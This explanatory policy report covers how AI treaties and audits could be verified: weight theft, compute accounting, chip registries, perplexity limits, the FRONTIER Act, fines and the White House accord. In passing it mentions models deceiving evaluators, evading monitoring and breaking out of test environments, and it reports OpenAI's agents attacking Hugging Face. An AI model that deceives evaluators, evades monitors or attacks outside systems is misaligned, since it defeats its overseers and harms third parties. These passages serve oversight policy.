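### Why inspectors cannot count weights like uranium

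Material accounting can detect theft because removing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a plant with 8 kg less. Measurement error may hide the loss, but inspectors could still find it years later. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so there is no such loss to find.

Suppose Marlow AI, the imaginary developer, keeps an inventory of its strongest model. It begins the year with 12 authorised copies on its servers, makes 3 more, deletes 2 and ends with 13. The balance is 12 + 3 − 2 − 13 = 0, with no measurement error. If an intruder copied the weights during the year, Marlow would still have 13 copies on its servers, and the balance would still be zero.

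If an employee had left an unauthorised copy on one of Marlow's own servers, and the inventory included that server, the result would be −1. An inventory can also confirm that Marlow deleted an old copy. But it can't find a copy outside the company. Hashes, the short strings that identify a file, don't help either, because copying a file doesn't change the original's hash.

Other safeguards concepts fail for the same reason. There is no useful equivalent of a significant quantity, because one complete copy is enough and the thief can copy it freely. Conversion time also nearly disappears, because a thief with suitable computers might have the model running within hours, whereas a state with stolen plutonium still has to make it into a weapon. Reactors use up nuclear material, but running a model does not use up its weights. Police who recover stolen plutonium can weigh it to check whether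 any is still missing, but after seizing a stolen file they cannot prove that no other copy exists.

Seals and cameras are a better guide to protecting model weights, because they record what people do as well as what remains. The equivalents for weights are records of who opens the files, alarms for unusual transfers and limits on how fast data can leave. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025. These limits work because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes, so copying it out at one megabyte per second would take almost 12 days, which gives security staff time to notice. An employee could avoid the limit by carrying the model out on a storage drive, so a developer also has to control physical access to its servers.

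An auditor can test each of these controls, but evidence of a theft is mostly in the records. If the thief erases them, or the developer keeps them for only three months, a later audit may find nothing. Auditors should therefore require tamper-evident records that are kept for years, and check them far more often than once a year. For agreements between states, Harack and colleagues focus on the chips that run the models because, unlike weights, chips are physical objects.

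## Checking compliance between states

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will allow anyone to train a model above a certain size. An American independent verification organization (IVO) examines Marlow AI, the imaginary developer, and reports that Marlow kept to the limit. American officials may have good reason to believe the report, but Chinese officials would not. The American government could revoke the IVO's licence. The IVO's staff might hide a violation out of loyalty, or because the government ordered them to. Even an honest IVO can inspect only the sites it knows about, and the government could be training the forbidden model in a military laboratory. American officials would doubt a Chinese audit for the same reasons.

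Harack and colleagues call the state that tries to show its compliance the "Prover" and the state that examines the evidence the "Verifier". Under a limit on training, the US and China would each play both roles. A Verifier can learn some things without permission. Satellite images of data centres, for instance, show roughly how much a rival has invested in chips and electricity, but not what the chips are computing. The Verifier needs the Prover's cooperation to learn that, and proposals differ on how much cooperation to demand.

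### Certifying governments

The least intrusive design leaves each government to regulate its own developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions by checking whether each government's rules and oversight met an agreed minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits governments' supervision of their airlines rather than the airlines themselves.

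Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states advanced chips. International rules often fail because states have to act together to enforce them. To address this, a state might have to adopt these bans to keep its own certificate. If so, a state that refused on its own would risk losing its certificate, and states would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules.

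Because foreign inspectors would rarely enter a laboratory, they would have few chances to steal its secrets. But the certificate would then depend heavily on the honesty of the national regulator. It would also cover only civilian AI, not anything a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and harder, and think civilian rules could be a testing ground for it. A country whose regulator is weak or short of staff could ask the organization to monitor its companies directly. Their design suits such a country, but it offers much less protection against a government that intends to cheat.

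### Controlling the chips

Belfield's International AI Agency would also monitor national regulation, but his Secure Chips Agreement would add a physical check. Its members would give every state-of-the-art chip a unique identity and record it in a registry. They would then audit a random sample of chips to confirm their locations, and later build controls into the chips. Belfield thinks this is practical because so few companies make the equipment. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 suppliers.

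Belfield describes a way to check chips in American data centres without revealing what they are computing. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. An international agency could use the same method if it had a complete registry of chips, but a state that makes its own chips could leave some out.

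### Auditing or banning large training runs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that comes closest to extending company audits across borders. Developers that exceed a set amount of training computation would need audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

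These institutes belong to governments, so a rival government would probably want its own experts on the audit team. The audits would also have to determine whether a model was safe, and Scholefield and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. A government told to pause its best developer's work because of a disputed test would suspect a political motive.

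The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the US and China would sign first and run the system through an Executive Council. The main rules are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ on the later stages of training.
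- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²² operations must first report the code, the data and the expected computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve.
- Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must move them to a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that would make training general-purpose AI much more efficient.

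The limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which American state laws begin to require reports. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Nobody could therefore legally train a model like it again. One advantage of such a severe rule is that inspectors would only need to establish that nobody had trained a large model, rather than judge whether one was safe.

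Inspections are a weak point in the draft treaty. Any member could request a short-notice "challenge" inspection, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by unanimous consent. On the summary's wording, China and the US could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by also committing both countries to check each other with their own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information, that the US would give up its lead, and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

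| Design | What outsiders would verify | What a state could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A government regulates its civilian developers properly | Military projects, which are outside the scheme |
| Belfield | National rules work, and advanced chips are where the registry says | Chips made at home and never registered |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Large models, their security and their developers' management are sound | Training runs that nobody declares |
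| MIRI | Nobody trains large models or gathers chips outside monitored sites | Secret research and small groups of chips |

### How past treaties arranged inspections

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to study 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. They found that the number of parties to a treaty strongly predicts who inspects. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Under a 1987 missile treaty, for example, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-state treaties.

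Institutional inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals. But all ten clauses that protected spy satellites and similar methods from interference were in two-state treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would like an AI treaty to protect these methods too, which would be new for a treaty with many members.

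One proposal divides inspection into three layers. A permanent network would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing patterns, along with any data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when the network found something odd or a member asked. In the third layer, some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. In the past, states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. This problem would be worse with AI, because the suspect might be the US or China.

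The figures come from a two-day research event, and they describe what states agreed to, not how well the agreements worked. They support giving an AI treaty with many members its own inspectors, but are less helpful for deciding what should trigger an inspection. A sudden rise in a data centre's electricity use could mean a secret training run or a popular new product, and if the network sent inspectors every time this happened, governments would soon stop letting them in.

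### What to count in place of uranium

Inspectors can't account for model weights as they do for plutonium, but they can estimate how much computation a group of chips could have performed, and compare it with what the state declares:

**computation = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × time in seconds**

Utilisation is the share of its maximum speed that a chip achieves in practice. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100 in one common mode, at 40% utilisation. In 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, they perform:

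10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Over a year, the same site performs about 12.6 × 10²⁵. Suppose the state declares the following:

| Use | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training runs | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Serving customers | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Experiments | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| **Total declared** | **11 × 10²⁵** |
| **Unaccounted for** | **1.6 × 10²⁵** |

The missing computation would take the whole site more than six weeks and is 16 times MIRI's limit for a single model. But the amount missing depends on the estimate of utilisation. At 35%, the site would have performed 11 × 10²⁵ operations and nothing would be missing. At 45%, it would have performed 14.2 × 10²⁵, and twice as much would be missing. A large training run could therefore go undetected within this uncertainty. To narrow it, inspectors would need tamper-resistant meters on the chips. The meters would have to record which mode the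 chips used, because an H100 runs about twice as fast in a less precise mode.

The total also doesn't show what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues would start by distinguishing training from inference (running a finished model). This is hard because in reinforcement learning a model produces huge numbers of answers for scoring, and much of that work looks like serving customers.

The calculation also covers only chips that inspectors know about. If the state kept another 10,000 at a secret site, the records at the declared site could still be consistent, as Iraq's records of its declared nuclear material were in the 1980s. All the stricter designs therefore call for tracking chips from the factory. MIRI's 16-chip rule is meant to ensure that any untracked hardware is too weak to matter. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They would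 pass 10²², the level at which a training run needs approval, in 18 days, so the rule would not by itself expose smaller violations.

### How better algorithms weaken the count

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods cut that to a third every year. Using the same chips as before:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
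|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 495 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 55 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 days | 6 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 10 hours | 8 months |

After two years, the training run would need no more than the 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations missing from the site's accounts. After six years, someone could carry it out on $500,000 worth of chips that no treaty monitored, provided the model was small enough to run on them. The real rate of improvement may be faster or slower, but this would not require better chips.

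Negotiators could lower the limit as methods improve, but each cut would bring more ordinary computing under inspection. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review already range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and under some of them states would revise the limit every year or even every few months. MIRI would instead restrict research to slow the improvement itself, but inspectors can find a warehouse full of chips much more easily than a researcher working on better methods.

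Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to train a model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They still think inspectors could check compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

### An audit that a rival would believe

A treaty would need audits at AAL-4, the highest of the four assurance levels. Harack and colleagues judge how well states could verify several kinds of agreement, today and after five years of serious effort:

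| Agreement | Today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

One proposed scheme for data centres has two parts. States would install simple, single-purpose devices in each data centre to gather evidence about what its chips do. They would also build a joint data centre, with hardware and software that both sides had examined, to analyse that evidence without revealing it. For example, if China declared a training run, a device could record a small random sample of the chips' work. The joint centre would rerun the sampled work using the declared code and data, and the American inspectors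 would learn only whether the results matched.

This would avoid much of the conflict between openness and secrecy, because neither side's inspectors would read the other's code. However, each country would have to let a rival help design equipment for its most valuable computers. It also would not detect chips outside the scheme, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden sites.

### Limits that developers agree among themselves

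In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that would not need a treaty. On 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested that developers agree on capability levels that none would exceed until they could better understand and monitor their models. On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September for safety work. The company argued that common standards would let a developer be careful without falling behind.

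The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A model that typically gives the correct next word, or piece of a word, a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of about 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of training operations misses, so a developer could not get around the limit just by training more efficiently.

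Anthropic's Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is a useful research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. It misses whatever a model learns later through reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
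| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing the wrong goals.

His other objection is that companies could game the measure. A developer near the limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text. It could adjust its training to raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This objection is especially serious between states, where one side may be looking for ways to cheat. An auditor with access to the weights might detect the manipulation by briefly training the model on ordinary text to see whether its score recovered, but few governments would give a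 rival that access.

Even honest scores are hard to compare. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that they vary with a developer's data and with how it divides text into pieces. Developers could partly fix this by scoring every model per character on the same secret text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI currently measures loss on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check its figures.

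Kaplan would add tests of how well finished models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and would place outside auditors inside each company. These checks would come closer than perplexity to measuring the danger, but they would require more access and judgement, which rival states are least likely to accept. Perplexity is probably most useful as one warning sign among several.

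Pachocki's proposal does not specify the first milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman connects the proposal to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, none of which is Chinese. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, so nobody can enforce it in court.

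### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first formal talks between the United States and China on AI risk, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

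In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other about serious AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for these warnings, according to the White House (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). But their summit produced no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

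By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government can also pass on only the incidents it knows about, and California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to the state's emergency office.

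The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He had earlier said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither promise includes a way to check it, and Harack and colleagues consider AI in weapons among the hardest things to verify. Three days before the meeting, the US restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chip controls are the main incentive in Belfield's plan, but Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China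 back.

Some analysts think the US does not need a deal with China before it acts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* replies that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind partly because they follow American ones, and would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. They would have less to follow if American companies slowed down. This is a reason to start American audits without waiting for China to accept them, but a deal is still needed because American audits cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing a dangerous model.

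### What Chinese developers must report

China has binding rules on AI, but they focus more on public services than on frontier models. The analyst Poe Zhao explains them in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express). A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file details with regulators before launch. Officials can inspect its training data and algorithms, which gives them more power over training than American regulators have. But these duties apply only to companies that offer a public service, so a powerful model that a company used only internally might not be covered.

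A newer document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, lists risks such as models deceiving evaluators or breaking out of test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training. But it is guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no right to enter a company. China's general cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, give network operators at most four hours to report the more serious incidents. Those reports cover harm to networks and data and go to Chinese officials.

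Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release in the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). American officials therefore have few published results to compare with a Chinese developer's behaviour, and they have no right to inspect the developer themselves.

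No international body certifies governments' oversight of AI, no treaty limits training, and neither the US nor China lets the other inspect its data centres. MIRI's plan for reaching the treaty it proposes starts with much smaller steps. The two countries would track their chips at home and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels, exchange information about their most dangerous systems and give notice of major training runs. So far the two countries have agreed to open a channel for alerts. Advance notice of training runs would be a sensible next step, because it would give each side a declaration to compare with what its satellites and spies could see.

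## What happens after a bad audit

When an auditor finds that thieves could reach a model's weights, the weights remain at risk until someone fixes the weakness. A developer might fix it voluntarily, because customers insist, or because an official orders it. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, has the most detailed American plan for what happens after a bad audit.

### An adverse finding under the FRONTIER Act

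Suppose that Corran Verification, the imaginary independent verification organization (IVO), reports the two weaknesses described earlier at Marlow AI, where any of 900 engineers can approve a copy of the weights and specialists have twice broken in by the same route. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the latest dates for each step would be:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2031 | Corran sends its report to Marlow and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time |
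| 17 March | Marlow tells Corran in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations |
| 24 March | Corran gives Marlow a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 2 April | Marlow sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and Corran's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report |

These deadlines are short, but they apply to paperwork. The bill requires Marlow to describe its corrections but does not clearly require it to make them. Marlow could promise to close the route in 2033, Corran could call that inadequate, and Marlow would still have met every deadline.

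The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check on progress. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might include a duty to fix the problems an IVO finds. But that phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, so Marlow's lawyers could argue that it gives no power over developers.

If Marlow promised a quick repair and then dropped it, Corran would have seven days after confirming this to send a supplemental report, which would start another round of letters. Marlow could be fined for a material misrepresentation, but a sincere plan that managers later abandoned might not count as one.

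The bill is stricter about compliance. A large developer must follow its own framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. Officials could fine Marlow for accepting one approval when its framework required two, but not for letting 900 people give those approvals, unless that broke the minimum requirements for frameworks.

### Emergency orders

The bill gives the Secretary of Commerce a much stronger power for emergencies. If Corran learns on 25 March that outsiders have found the same route, and concludes that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict Marlow's development, deployment or internal use of the model.

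The first order is provisional. The Secretary must usually give Marlow notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but can skip this if there is no time. If Marlow receives the order on 31 March, the timetable is:

- Marlow has until 10 April to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
- If Marlow applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 May.
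- The provisional order lapses on 15 May, after 45 days, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on a written finding.
- A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time.

Marlow can challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. It can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within 10 days. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the judge suspends it.

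The time limits protect companies from an indefinite ban based on a preliminary judgement, but they could also block a justified final order. In this example, the Secretary has only five days after the hearing decision before the provisional order lapses. If the decision came a week late, the Secretary could not issue a final order, because the provisional order must still be in force. A second provisional order would need materially different facts. Congress could prevent this by keeping the first order in force until the Secretary decides whether to issue a final one.

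An emergency order can restrict only a model's development, deployment or internal use. It can't restrict how the model is stored, which is a more serious gap for non-proliferation. If the Secretary forbade Marlow to use the model until it improved its security, Marlow could obey by switching the model off and leaving the weights on the same vulnerable server. Congress should let the Secretary order a developer to secure stored weights, whether or not anyone is using them.

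The Secretary also has no duty to act on Corran's referral. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, but the bill does not require the Secretary to report a decision not to act. Requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days would prevent a repeat of what happened with the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where regulators left a similar decision unexplained for more than a year.

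### Fines and the size of the companies

California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also relies on civil penalties, but an auditor's finding that a framework is weak would not by itself show that the developer had broken the law.

Suppose Marlow's revenue has grown to $20 billion a year. The maximum fines would compare with it as follows:

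| Law | Maximum fine | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million for one violation | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act | $3 million for one repeat violation | 0.015% |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $30 million for one violation lasting 30 days | 0.15% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | $300 million for one violation lasting 30 days | 1.5% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher | 3% |

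Marlow earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. If launching a model a month early were worth $100 million in profit, even a guaranteed $30 million fine would not make Marlow wait. Several violations at once would raise the total fine. Under the emergency power, individuals who wilfully break an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

The EU's fines increase with the size of the company, and its officials can act without waiting for an emergency. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model itself. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. These powers come closer than anything in the American laws to a duty to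 fix what an assessor finds. But their reach is limited, because a developer could leave the European market and keep using the model elsewhere.

### Publicity, lawsuits and insurance

Even if no official can order a correction, publishing a bad audit may embarrass the company into making one. Publicity did not immediately lead to new rules after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The L.A. Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) complained that people were largely treating the incident as a mistake to learn from. OpenAI voluntarily paused training that September.

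Lawsuits give developers a stronger reason to act. If managers ignored a weakness identified in an adverse report and someone was hurt, the report would be good evidence of negligence because it shows that they knew about the weakness. The FRONTIER Act would also require developers and IVOs to keep records that would help the victims.

California's legislators also considered rewarding developers for a good audit. An early version of SB 813, in 2025, would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage if an approved private body had certified its model. Developers would have had a reason to seek an audit and fix whatever prevented certification. But a certified developer would have had less reason to look for problems the auditor had missed, and victims would have borne the losses from those mistakes. A safer law would limit the defence to risks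 the auditor had examined and withhold it from any developer that had left a reported weakness unfixed.

Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose Marlow is worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the expected loss to Marlow's owners is only $1 billion. A correction costing $3 billion a year would be well worth it for society but would lose money for the shareholders.

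An insurer that shares the loss from an accident has its own reason to read the audit, just as the nuclear industry's shared insurer reads plant reviews. AI insurers have no comparable accident record for setting prices, and in January 2026 standard clauses excluding generative AI became available for American business liability policies. Congress could make insurance compulsory, as it did for nuclear reactors, whose operators must buy private cover and also contribute to a common fund after a very large accident. Insurers would then probably insist on audits. But an insurer whose policy paid out at most a few billion dollars would have little reason to worry about losses far beyond that.

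Large customers can refuse to buy from a developer that has not corrected a serious weakness. Many already ask software suppliers for security audits, though mainly to protect their own data. A government has more reason than a private customer to care whether criminals could steal a model's weights and use them to hurt other people. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for their own purchases, so California could still require a clean audit from its suppliers even if it could no longer require one from every developer. Pressure from customers is weaker for a model that its developer uses only internally, because that model has no customers.

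Investors have a similar but narrower interest. They lose money if officials suspend a product, and they can sue a listed company that misleads them about a material problem. They have less reason to object to a risk that would mostly harm other people.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a one-page accord that relies mostly on companies' own boards. National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

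1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it could hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator tests whether the controls and monitoring work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from both and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

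The accord has no legal force, no penalties and no agency to supervise it. It does not define an independent auditor, require anyone to publish audit results or state what a board must do about a serious finding. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord does say that turning its steps into law may make sense later.

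Officials met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it owns. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would introduce controls. The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and each will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

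Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the audits have no completion deadline. The board's review is also scheduled too early to depend on much outside evidence. A new auditor would have a month before the committee met, and the standards for the controls it was supposed to test might not take effect until the day of the meeting. Even the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose can take several weeks to a few months.

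Anthropic may have a head start, since it gave METR employee-level access two weeks after signing. But the accord lets companies decide whether such an arrangement counts as an external audit.

A signatory could make part of the accord enforceable without waiting for Congress. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the company could add a commitment to undergo the outside audit and correct serious findings by a deadline. California's attorney general could then seek a fine if the company broke that commitment, though the company could still revise the framework later.

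### Who should have to act

The largest developers increasingly accept compulsory audits. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent assessment (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). OpenAI had not supported a federal mandate of that kind before, and it did not endorse the whole bill. Lehane argued that the risks of advanced AI would not stay within a few laboratories, and called for mandatory national safety requirements. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo thinks Congress could move quickly on audits because developers and safety advocates both support them.

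Agreement on audits leaves open what should follow a bad one. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants officials to have more ways to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

The July bill's wording may already allow some of this. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, and it is imminent if it is "present or impending." On a literal reading, Marlow's weak approval rule would qualify on the day Corran reported it, because the risk was already present. But a cautious Secretary would probably wait for clearer danger before suspending a product worth billions of dollars.

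If officials intervened earlier, they could end up redesigning a company's systems over debatable weaknesses, but limiting them to a narrow power to order corrections would address most of this concern. If an IVO found the developer's response inadequate, the Under Secretary would have two weeks to either order a specific correction by a fixed date or explain in writing why none was necessary. The developer could propose an equally effective method and could appeal the order. Officials could then let Marlow keep selling its model while it reduced the number of approvers, instead of having to choose between a suspension and another letter.

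### Barriers to new firms

Rules that a large company can easily afford may keep smaller rivals out. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replies in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the act concentrates on the handful of companies developing the most advanced systems.

The thresholds support Franklin, since a compliance audit would cost very little compared with the $1 billion in AI spending that triggers the duty. Finding an auditor could be harder than paying one, because a company that crosses the threshold after the first year has only 90 days to hire one, and established developers may already have booked the best auditors.

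The bill's other test, revenue of more than $50 million, creates the opposite problem. A new company could spend $5 billion of investors' money on a dangerous model, sell nothing, and not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit. It would still have to report a theft, but nobody outside the company would have checked its security beforehand. Dropping the revenue test would close this gap without affecting ordinary start-ups, which do not have a billion dollars to spend.

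### Federal law and the states

Preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, has caused the fiercest dispute. Under the July bill, state attorneys general who opted in could sue to collect most of the federal fines, but states could not impose stricter requirements for transparency, audits or incident reporting.

Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wants one standard for all 50 states. He argues that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The group's economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, Broadband Breakfast reports. That estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. It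 is also poor evidence about frontier safety laws, which apply to few companies, because it covers state AI laws in general.

Opponents worry that a federal law would lock in protections while the technology changed. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze in an earlier draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum, ArcaMax reports. The July bill covers fewer subjects, a change that Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI praised in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But its ban on state rules has no end date, and no clause ties the ban to the federal duties that would replace those rules. If a court struck down the federal duties, the ban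 might survive with nothing to replace the state rules.

Representative Trahan's rewrite of the bill would leave stronger state laws in force, expand incident reporting, and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. Democrats will control both houses in January, when any bill the current Congress has not passed will expire and need to be reintroduced.

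A federal minimum would preserve more state protections, but someone must decide which law is stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this question. A state might require audits twice as often but accept a weaker standard, or demand faster reports about fewer kinds of incident. Congress could avoid much of the litigation over which law is stronger by comparing the laws one duty at a time and letting developers meet the stricter version of each.
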